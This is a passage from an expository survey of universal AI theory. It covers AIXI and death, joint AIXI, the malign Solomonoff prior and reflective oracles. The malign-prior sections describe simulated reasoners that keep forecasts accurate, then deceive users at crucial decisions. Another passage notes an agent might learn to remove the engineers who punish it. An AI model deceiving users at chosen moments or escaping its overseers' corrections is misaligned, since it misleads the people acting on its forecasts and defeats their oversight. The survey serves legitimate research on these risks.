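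A different reading rule might measure the voltage at a fixed place every millisecond, and it would keep printing after the impact, probably zeros. Both rules fit all the data from before the impact, and they could be similar in length. So what AIXI expects from the anvil depends partly on which rule is shorter on the reference machine. It also depends on which part of the computer the rule reads. If the rule reads the camera, and the anvil destroys only the processor, the program predicts that observations will continue and that AIXI's commands will still move the arm.

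A few extra bits can make death too improbable to affect AIXI's choices, though not impossible. Suppose AIXI expects an average reward of 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, and gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, to the hypothesis that dropping it ends all reward. It will drop the anvil if it expects the other possible outcomes to average more than about 0.5000005. Bensinger's worry still holds in a weaker form, because AIXI can represent the end of its observations but nothing ensures that it gives this outcome a sensible probability before it first drops an anvil.

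### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn the programs that fall silent into a theory of death. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

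Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent dies at this step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that chooses an action for each history ending in a percept. If no percept arrives, the rule specifies no action, and the agent never acts again.

They then compare this with a more familiar model, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. They prove that if the reward in the death state is zero, each policy has the same value in one model as in the other. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of zero, although its definition does not explicitly assign death a value.

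Because of this hidden zero, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change what the agent chooses. Normally it would change nothing, because all the options would lose equally. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either stay alive, with an average reward of 0.7 per step, or die at once. Living is worth 0.7 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.3 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

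They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device by leading an agent to destroy itself once it is able to, though they concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. The proposal also depends on the value that semimeasures implicitly assign to death, which a designer using ordinary probability distributions has to choose explicitly.

AIXI does not know its environment and must estimate the risk of death from experience. In a world where death never happens, its estimate converges to zero. In a risky world, survival misleads it. A safe version of the true environment would produce the same percepts in the same proportions but never kill the agent. Surviving a risk is always more probable in the safe version, so AIXI's confidence in the true environment relative to the safe one can never rise. If the true risk of death is 10% per round, each round AIXI survives multiplies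 the odds of the true environment by 0.9. Starting from equal weights, it favours the safe version by about 194 to 1 after 50 rounds.

Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, but the inference is sound. An onlooker with the same prior who watched the agent survive 50 rounds would reach the same odds, because someone facing the true risk survives that long only about once in 194 attempts. The onlooker's only advantage is that if the agent died in an early round, the onlooker could learn about the risk from the death and the agent could not.

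Another theorem is that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on its actual path goes to zero with probability 1, even in a risky world. This guarantee is meaningful only if the risk shrinks fast enough for the agent to have a chance of surviving forever, which it doesn't if the risk is a constant 10%.

AIXI can still keep its belief that an action is dangerous if it never takes that action. Martin and colleagues give the example of a world with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is deadly, so its initial belief about the cliff does not change. Likewise, an AIXI that starts with a strong enough belief that anvils are dangerous will not lose that belief by avoiding them. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that it starts with such a belief.

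### Death or ignorance?

The theory of death depends on interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the data end, and Sterkenburg objects that a reasoner could encode such an ending as a symbol. The equivalence theorem does not fully support him. It replaces the absence of further output with a death percept without changing any values, but AIXI's hypotheses do not always include the replacement. A program that printed the death symbol whenever another program stopped producing output for ever would have to detect that no more output was coming, and no algorithm can do this in general.

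Sterkenburg also finds it unclear what it means for a predictor to converge when the source is a semimeasure. The problem appears in the guarantee for risky worlds, where AIXI's forecasts converge to those of the safe version rather than those of the true source. If the missing probability really is the chance of death, AIXI converges to the wrong forecasts.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes interpreting the missing probability as ignorance. A program that stops printing may simply make no further predictions. The agent then doesn't know how to distribute the missing probability over the possible continuations, so it considers every way of doing so and assumes the one that is worst for it when choosing an action.

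Their example of a "perilous" environment can show how much the interpretation matters. At each step the agent takes action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward of 1 or 2 respectively, but action 2 leads to a 50% chance that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total value of 1. If it always takes action 2, the chance of receiving the reward at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so on the death interpretation the value is

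$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

On the ignorance interpretation, the missing probability must go to some continuation. The worst case the possible rewards allow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, which adds $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1 - 2^{-t}) = 2/3$.

| Policy | Value if the missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
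| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The agent should therefore choose action 1 on the death interpretation and action 2 on the ignorance interpretation. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter thus recover AIXI's usual behaviour without mentioning death. The ignorance interpretation also makes the agent's preferences insensitive to the reward scale. If designers subtract 1 from every reward, the worst continuation falls by 1 per step, as every other continuation does, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

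The interpretation also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous, never negative and approximable from below, an algorithm can approach the value of the best policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An optimist could fill the gap in the perilous environment with rewards of 2, and would value action 2 even more highly.

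They also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and a match would be surprising. A program that simulates a crushed camera contributes to the missing probability, but so does one that prints the data so far and then searches forever without success. The death interpretation fits only the first program's contribution and the ignorance interpretation only the second's, so neither fits the total that AIXI gets by adding them together.

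### Can experience teach AIXI to protect itself?

People do not begin life with a correct theory of death either. One of Bensinger's commenters says that his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents had not watched them. Another discussion of the anvil problem mentions people who cannot feel pain, who often injure themselves severely even though they know they have bodies. Pain works like a negative reward, so engineers might train AIXI by punishing it whenever it approaches a cliff.

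Bensinger thinks AIXI would generalise well from such lessons. After eight dangerous objects, it would probably recognise the ninth. But he thinks the lessons would teach the wrong thing. The punishments are small and brief, so AIXI might accept one to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. It might also learn that the punishments come from the engineers' hands, and correctly predict that the punishments would stop if the hands were gone.

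Wyeth proposes a different kind of lesson, based on how AIXI treats its own past. AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history it could itself have produced, but not what it should do after something has interfered with its choices. The obvious way to extend the definition is to take the recorded actions as given. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller, since the friend's poor moves are not evidence about the rules of the game.

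In Wyeth's alternative, AIXI ignores its record of past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step, given the percepts it had received by then. Suppose AIXI would have raised its arm, but an electrode in its processor makes it lower the arm instead. The record contains "lower" and the camera shows the arm going down, so an agent that trusts the record finds nothing to explain. An agent that recalculates gets "raise" but sees the arm go down, so it needs a hypothesis about what changed the movement. A program that includes the electrode can provide one.

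Wyeth proves that, under interference, this version of AIXI earns the same reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules include the interference. If the interference is computable, that world is among AIXI's hypotheses. Engineers could therefore tamper gently with the processor before giving AIXI powerful tools. AIXI would learn that physical changes there spoil its actions, and would infer that an anvil might spoil them permanently. Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, and Wyeth reports that they disagreed until they noticed they were assuming different extensions of AIXI's definition.

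This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI could never learn that its hardware matters, but the step from electrodes to anvils is an informal argument, not part of the theorem. The theorem also assumes that AIXI recalculates its past choices correctly, so it does not cover damage that spoils the recalculation. Wyeth accepts that AIXI still cannot believe that its choices depend on its brain, only that something in the world sometimes overrides them.

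He is less sure about upgrades. A bounded version of AIXI with more computing power might attribute its earlier, poorer choices to interference and conclude that more computation reduces interference. It would then seek upgrades for roughly the right reason, but he has not been able to prove this. The effects of an upgrade are also harder to predict than those of damage, because an agent hardly needs the upgrade if it can already work out what its more intelligent successor would do.

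### Joint AIXI

Wyeth (2025) looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore tried to prove the alleged failures. They examined the most direct way to place AIXI inside its world, which is to use one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. They call this agent joint AIXI.

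Joint AIXI treats its whole history, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as a single sequence and applies the Solomonoff prior $M$ to it. After the history $h$ and the action $a$, its forecast for the percept $e$ is

$$M(e \mid ha) = \frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these forecasts.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about its environment. Suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing a lever and predicts a reward of 1 if it does, while another assigns probability 0.1 and predicts no reward. If both start with equal weight, AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from pressing, because its hypotheses take actions as given, so an action cannot change their weights. Joint AIXI updates on its own action, which raises the weight of the favourable hypothesis to 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9. This resembles evidential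 decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The effect would disappear if the prior treated agents and environments as independent, as the prior of the related agent Self-AIXI does.

The failure theorem concerns a simple world in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. If AIXI gives the hypothesis that the reward copies the action a weight of $2^{-20}$, its total log loss on the rewards is at most 20 bits, whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward falls infinitely often below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, each of those rounds would add at least 0.15 bits to the loss, and the total would grow without limit.

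This is possible because the regret bound for $M$ covers actions and percepts together. A hypothesis that treats each action as a coin toss, then copies it to predict the reward, loses one bit per round on the actions and nothing on the rewards. If $M$ predicts the actions better than a coin toss, it can lose as many bits on the rewards as it saved on the actions and still satisfy the bound. The harmful sequence of actions must be uncomputable, because the Solomonoff predictor converges on every computable sequence.

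Their positive theorem uses Solomonoff's rescaling, which corrects for the missing probability. With this change, joint AIXI's forecasts for the percepts it receives converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, as long as percepts keep arriving. This holds for every sequence of actions, including the one on which the version without rescaling fails.

Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI's lasting error in the copying world comes from missing probability rather than from predicting the wrong reward. Rescaling changes only how the missing probability counts. Since the rescaled forecasts converge to certainty, the probability of the wrong reward must shrink to zero even before rescaling. For example, if the correct reward has probability 0.6, the wrong one 0.001, and 0.399 is missing, the rescaled forecast is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. In infinitely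 many rounds, a substantial share of the weight belongs to programs that have printed the history so far and will never print anything again. On the death interpretation, joint AIXI keeps suspecting that it is about to die in a world where it cannot die. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI itself would learn that such a world is safe.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the failure without rescaling. It converts each hypothesis into an environment, then updates the weights only on how well the hypotheses predict percepts. Its forecasts dominate AIXI's, so its total loss in the copying world is also bounded. The failure therefore arises when hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the agent's actions, not simply when the mixture includes hypotheses that predict those actions. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include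 agents like itself, as a neater solution to the same problem.

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions. Its actions do not come from its own forecasting distribution, so Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about them and considered the worst possible sequence. In the copying world, that sequence would be a strange choice, because joint AIXI would have to take a reward of 0 infinitely many times when it could have had 1. (A sequence with only finitely many zeros is computable, so it can't be the harmful one.) Unreliable forecasts might conceivably lead joint AIXI to do this, but there is no proof either way. In other worlds, the harmful actions might be the ones that earn the most reward.

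Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive theorem extends to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open. The theorem also gives no bound on how long learning takes, whereas AIXI's total loss in any deterministic environment in its hypothesis class stays below a fixed bound. Finally, the theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so it does not guarantee correct beliefs about an action the agent has never tried, such as dropping an anvil.

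## Are its predictions trustworthy when its hypotheses contain other reasoners?

A pure predictor takes no actions that could destroy it, but people may act on its forecasts. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption, held by many defenders of Solomonoff induction, that these forecasts would be excellent if someone could compute them. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. If the inhabitants realised that a predictor elsewhere was using part of their universe as a forecast, they could arrange that part to influence whoever relied on the predictor. Christiano concluded that the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, may be "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) develops his argument in detail.

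### How simulated people could influence a forecast

The shortest program for a task may do it indirectly. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. A program of 100 letters would then take 1,000. But the programmer could put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and pass it to the command `exec`, which runs quoted text as a program, and this would take only about 140. Similarly, the shortest program that prints the data from a camera on Earth might simulate a quite different universe, in which someone is simulating ours.

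This requires a universe with intelligent life to have a short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, would cover the rule, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Nobody knows of such a starting pattern. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe of this kind.

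The inhabitants also need a way to affect the output, and a motive. Suppose a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, people could control what this program prints and slightly change the Solomonoff prior. The program is too long to have much weight, so a civilisation that wanted influence would look for the places in its universe where data is simplest to read, and try to control them. It would gain power over decisions in other universes, such as which computer program someone there runs next.

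Finally, the inhabitants need enough computing power to simulate other universes and find people who are about to rely on a Solomonoff predictor for an important decision. They would copy the data those people had given the predictor, then add a false continuation that led to the decision the inhabitants wanted. Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the inhabitants think of the deception themselves and the program needs no instruction for it.

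### Counting the bits

These programs matter only if they have enough weight compared with an honest program, which simulates our universe and uses a reading rule to find the camera. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the honest program takes 700 bits, with 300 for the laws and 400 for the reading rule. Suppose also that it takes 180 bits to specify the other universe and the place where the program reads its output, including an allowance for the chance that the inhabitants try the scheme and manage to control that place.

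The inhabitants must also choose whose data to copy. If they chose laws and reading rules at random with the usual weights, they would pick ours with probability $2^{-700}$. Their program would then effectively need 880 bits, and the honest program would have far more weight.

But the inhabitants can skip data from places like the inside of a star and copy only data that someone feeds into a Solomonoff predictor before an important decision. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor calls this step the "anthropic update" and credits the idea to Christiano. The inhabitants take into account that the data are going into a predictor with a particular prior, which Solomonoff induction cannot do on its own. If such data have $2^{-300}$ of the total weight, the chance of picking ours rises to $2^{-700}/2^{-300} = 2^{-400}$. The program with inhabitants then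 effectively needs 580 bits, and outweighs the honest one by a factor of $2^{120}$, or about $10^{36}$.

In general, if setting up the inhabitants costs $c$ bits and the anthropic update saves $s$ bits, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the program with inhabitants}}{\text{weight of the honest program}} = 2^{\,s-c}$$

A saving of 300 bits is not absurd, because it takes about 327 bits to pick out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe, but only about 20 to choose among a million important predictions. The inhabitants can save more by concentrating on reference machines on which their own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together these guesses would add another 30 to 40 bits to the saving.

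However, a program can make the same saving without inhabitants interfering with its predictions. It could search simulated universes for important uses of a Solomonoff predictor and copy the data. The table adds this program, with two guesses at how many bits it takes to describe what to search for.

| Program (illustrative lengths) | Bits for setting up | Bits for choosing this camera's data | Total |
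|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the camera by its position in our universe | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Simulates inhabitants who copy the data | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Searches for important predictions, easy to describe | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Searches for important predictions, hard to describe | 250 | 400 | 650 |

The argument therefore depends on whether it takes fewer bits to describe an important prediction directly or to describe a universe whose inhabitants will work out for themselves which predictions are important. Christiano expects the universe to take fewer bits, since evolution can produce intelligence from very simple laws, but no one has calculated either number.

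The inhabitants' universe need not be simpler than ours. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth 2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai, in which a civilisation with the same physical laws as ours builds a trillion replicas of our world, each with hidden machinery for interfering at crucial moments. Dai reasons that each replica takes about as many bits to locate as the original, so together the replicas have far more weight. A commenter on the essay replies that a trillion copies need not have a trillion times the weight of one. This seems right, because a universe's weight is divided among all the reading rules for it. If one copy is in a place with a short description, further copies in places with long descriptions add little.

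### How both objections contribute

The Solomonoff prior does not penalise computation, so a program can simulate billions of years of evolution, and all the simulations that the inhabitants then run, without losing any weight. Speed priors penalise computation. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, a program that needed $10^{120}$ steps would lose as much weight as if it were about 400 bits longer. A straightforward simulation of our whole universe would also lose weight, and a cruder program that predicted only the camera's surroundings might outweigh both.

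Xu thinks a speed prior might help for this reason, but Taylor doubts that it is enough. A program might reason abstractly about how likely it is that aliens control the data, without simulating them in detail, and that could be short and fast. A commenter asks how the program could then know what the aliens would make it print. This is a serious difficulty if the program needs their exact message, but a rough idea of their aims might be enough to bias a forecast. A reviewer of Xu's essay argues that the problem can also arise with limited computation, because any powerful reasoner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, has a Cartesian set-up, and can work out which civilisations are common in simple universes.

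The Cartesian set-up gives the simulations' inhabitants their advantage. Wyeth used to think that if Solomonoff induction gave these simulations substantial weight, people should too. He changed his mind partly because the theory does not build in the assumption that a predictor inside the world is processing the data. Under its prior, the data could as easily come from a dust cloud, so a hypothesis without simulators needs many bits to locate a sensor attached to a computer. He compares the predictor to a dualist who thinks she was so unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock that a thinking creator must have wanted her to exist.

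One remedy is a predictor that makes the anthropic update itself, by calculating which predictors in the physical world have received the same data. The inhabitants would then lose their advantage in description length, but Taylor describes a new problem, which she calls simulation warfare. Aliens could build many predictors of the same kind, feed them our data, and follow the data with a message of their choice. The aliens would then control most of the predictors that had seen our data, so ours would forecast the alien message. The aliens would not need simulations, because they could use real planets as "zoos" that resembled Earth.

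Taylor considers giving more weight to predictors whose forecasts affect more of the universe. Predictors in zoos would then get little weight, but the designer would have to know which parts of the universe are important before the predictor had learned anything. Aliens could exploit any mistake, for example by giving a zoo control over a region that the designer had wrongly counted as important. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses describe a physical world rather than a stream of data, is a more radical attempt to remove the Cartesian assumption.

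### How much harm does the regret bound allow?

The regret bound applies even if the prior is malign. If the 700-bit honest program predicts our data perfectly, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss over all time is at most 700 bits. With the illustrative odds, the first deception would add about 120 bits to that loss and eliminate the program responsible.

But the bound may not protect a user enough. A forecast that gives the truth a probability below 1% loses at least 6.6 bits, so the bound permits up to 105 such forecasts, and the inhabitants would choose the occasions that mattered most. Log loss counts a wrong forecast about a war the same as an equally wrong forecast about one pixel. One commenter on Wyeth's essay trusts a bounded version of Solomonoff induction because it has a similar limit on total error. Another replies that a program with its own goals can keep its average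 error very low and wait for the right moment to deceive, and offers perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound would prevent that.

The second commenter seems right. The bound guarantees a small total loss in the long run, which is enough if the theory serves as a standard for comparing forecasters by total log loss. But it does not guarantee that any particular forecast is safe to act on, and it does not cover forecasts about options that nobody takes. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a treaty will lead to disaster and the government therefore refuses to sign, no data will ever expose the mistake.

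Wyeth argues that the danger should at least fade. A hypothesis that includes interference at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Each moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypotheses that predicted interference then. But he concedes that the predictor may keep expecting interference for many years, especially around important events.

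### Would the inhabitants succeed?

The argument works only if many conditions hold, some of which Wyeth lists. The inhabitants' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must care about affecting other universes and have computing power to spare for it. Our universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, because otherwise they would have to run far more simulations to include it. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

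Xu's range for the length of a suitable universe is too wide to settle which program is shorter. If the anthropic update saves 300 bits and the set-up takes only 10 bytes, the program with inhabitants is 220 bits shorter than the honest one. If the set-up takes 1,000 bytes, the program with inhabitants is 7,700 bits longer. Those 1,000 bytes matter even if, as Xu estimates, the data before an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. Every program that fits the data has to account for that information, and only the difference between the programs' lengths affects the odds.

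The inhabitants also can't tell from anything they observe which part of their universe the program reads, or whether it prints a 1 or a 0 when a cell is on. Xu answers that they can use many likely places at once. A wrong guess also does them little harm, since a program that reads the wrong place won't match our data and is ruled out.

Civilisations with different goals might cancel out one another's efforts. Xu replies that the simplest universe could outweigh all the others, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length. Rivals might also leave it to chance which of them acts. If a hundred equally influential civilisations each acted with a probability of 1%, each would give up fewer than seven bits of weight, and on average one would act on each decision.

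*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, raises a more basic doubt. Nostalgebraist finds it hard to see how one item in a collection could reason about a search through the whole collection well enough to steer it. A commenter finds this easy to imagine, giving the example of an expert who competes with nine others to advise a government and can guess what it looks for in an adviser and behave accordingly.

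Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay suggests that the thought experiment is confused, because so much depends on how anyone came to have access to an uncomputable prior. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they cannot run the Solomonoff predictor or exactly simulate a world whose events depend on its forecasts. They might still be able to copy the data from before the decision if earlier forecasts had little effect on those data. But if people on Earth are using a computable approximation, its limits on program length and running time may exclude the inhabitants. The argument about the exact prior then does not settle the question, because the answer depends on the approximation.

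### Is it irrational to take such hypotheses seriously?

A commenter on Taylor's essay thinks that if someone believes aliens have probably made copies of her, and that these copies are about to see something strange, she should seriously consider that she may be one of the copies. On this view, the predictor's inference is reasonable, and calling its prior malign is unfair.

Matolcsi (2024) accepts much of this in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, but still thinks relying on the forecasts would be dangerous. In his story, humans ask a truthful superintelligent machine whether their president will later approve of fighting an alien neighbour or of giving up territory. Fighting is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, run by beings whose values are closer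 to the aliens' than to ours, and that they will make giving up territory appear to turn out well. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving up territory. The Solomonoff version differs mainly in giving more weight to simulations with short descriptions instead of counting each one equally.

The problem arises partly because the machine and the humans have different evidence. A farmer who is about to lose his home protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool a machine. The machine agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it has only one sentence from him, which a simulator could easily fake. The Solomonoff predictor also has only its data, so its forecast could be reasonable given those data and still be the wrong one for the farmer to use.

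Matolcsi thinks the greater mistake is to ask for probabilities at all. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a decision is being made in a simulation, but a good decision is worth a million times more in the real world. The real case then contributes about 1,000 times as much to the expected value, so people should act as if they were in it, even though the forecast would almost entirely reflect the simulation.

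This is good advice for people who already know what they value. But the commenter on Taylor's essay points out that an artificial agent might have to learn its values by observing a human teacher. If aliens could corrupt its predictions about the teacher, they could also corrupt the values it learned, so its judgement of which case matters more would be no more reliable than its predictions.

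## Can a universal predictor count itself among its hypotheses?

The Solomonoff predictor gives some weight to programs that simulate whole civilisations. It can't count itself among its hypotheses, because they are all programs and no program can compute its forecasts.

Making the hypotheses more powerful does not solve the problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that if every hypothesis could consult a halting oracle, or any other deterministic oracle, a predictor that mixed the hypotheses would still make forecasts that none of them could compute.

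*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a solution, an oracle that answers some questions at random. The paper illustrates the problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's code. If each could predict the other, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes.

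Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own) is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. But game theory treats players as special objects, specified separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the same result for players that are ordinary parts of each other's environment.

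### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. Let $q$ be that probability, and suppose for now that $T$ always outputs either 0 or 1. The rule for the oracle is

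$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q > p \\ 0 & \text{if } q < p \\ \text{any value} & \text{if } q = p \end{cases}$$

For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must answer yes for $p = 0.6$ and no for $p = 0.8$. For $p = 0.7$ it may give either answer, or choose at random. Anyone can use such answers to find $q$ by repeatedly halving the range. Here, asking about 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16 shows that $q$ lies between 11/16 and 3/4.

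The oracle must be able to randomise its answers to handle machines that do the opposite of what it predicts. Let $L$ be a machine that queries the oracle about whether $L$ will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

| Probability of a yes | Probability that $L$ outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires | Consistent? |
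|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | No | No |

Only $r = 1/2$ works, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by tossing a fair coin, and $L$ outputs 1 half the time. The coin may be biased for other queries. If $L$'s query used 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, and $L$ would output 1 with probability 0.3.

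### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle must satisfy this rule for infinitely many machines at once, including machines that query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible, and the machine $L$ can illustrate the idea. The rule requires the probability of a yes to be 1 if $r$ is below one half and 0 if $r$ is above one half, and it allows any probability from 0 to 1 if $r$ is exactly one half. A graph of the allowed probabilities against $r$ runs along the top, drops vertically at one half, and continues along the bottom. The oracle is consistent where this graph meets the diagonal, because the allowed probability equals $r$ there. The vertical segment crosses the diagonal at one half. If the oracle could not randomise, that segment would be missing and the graph would not meet the diagonal.

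Shizuo Kakutani proved that a crossing, or fixed point, must exist under certain conditions in any finite number of dimensions. The main conditions are that the allowed set is never empty, contains every point between any two of its members, and keeps its members when one passes to a limit. Fallenstein and colleagues use an extension to infinitely many dimensions, with one number for every question and one for every machine. The number for a question is the probability of a yes. The number for a machine is its probability of outputting 1, which must equal the average of the numbers for the states it might be in one step later. A fixed point satisfies all these requirements and so defines a reflective oracle, but the proof shows only that one exists, not how to find it.

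The same proof covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, it completes the semimeasure, which means it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs to produce a probability distribution.

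### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Fallenstein and colleagues suggested using their oracle for Solomonoff induction, and Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor did so in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). The hypotheses are all the machines that can consult one particular reflective oracle, which fills in their missing probability. The predictor mixes these hypotheses using Solomonoff-style weights.

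For this predictor to be one of its own hypotheses, some machine with the oracle must produce its forecasts. The obstacle in the ordinary theory is that a forecast is a ratio, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid this difficulty with a machine $Q$ that asks the oracle about itself. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that $Q$, once completed, assigns to the data so far. Given $x$, the machine outputs symbol $a$ with probability

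$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \frac{\nu(xa)}{\xi(x)}$$

The oracle lets $Q$ calculate $\xi(x)$ to any accuracy, which removes the uncertainty in the denominator. Estimates of the whole sum can then only rise, which is enough for a machine to produce outputs with these probabilities. The definition is not circular, because $\xi(x)$ depends only on forecasts made at earlier steps.

These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the oracle fills in the rest. The completed forecast $\xi(a \mid x)$ is therefore at least as large as the sum above. Multiplying both by $\xi(x)$ gives

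$$\xi(xa) \ge \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(xa)$$

So $\xi$ dominates every hypothesis in the class, and it is itself in the class because it is the completed version of a machine with the oracle.

Putnam's construction no longer defeats the predictor from within its class. Suppose a source queries the oracle on whether $\xi$ gives a probability above one half to the next symbol being 1, and then outputs the opposite symbol. This source is now one of the hypotheses, so with probability 1 the forecasts converge to its true probabilities. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the source is certain to output the symbol to which $\xi$ gives the lower probability, so the forecast is wrong by more than one half. Convergence allows this to happen only finitely many times, so from some point on the forecast must be exactly one half. The source's output then depends on the oracle's random answer and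 ends up behaving like a fair coin, as forecast.

### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof leaves open how far a reflective oracle is from computable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one is limit computable. The paper's algorithm lists all possible questions and builds an oracle in stages. At stage $k$ it proposes answers to the first $k$ questions, as probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps each and checks whether their outputs contradict the proposed answers. If they don't, it tries to refine the answers and add another question. If no refinement works, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage offers only finitely many choices, and some reflective oracle exists, so the algorithm revises its answers at each stage only finitely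 often, and its proposals converge to a reflective oracle.

With this oracle, the reflective predictor's forecasts are limit computable, like those of the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. The reflective predictor has a larger hypothesis class, which contains all computable distributions and some incomputable ones, including $\xi$. The class can't contain every limit-computable source, because Sterkenburg's extension of Putnam's argument still applies.

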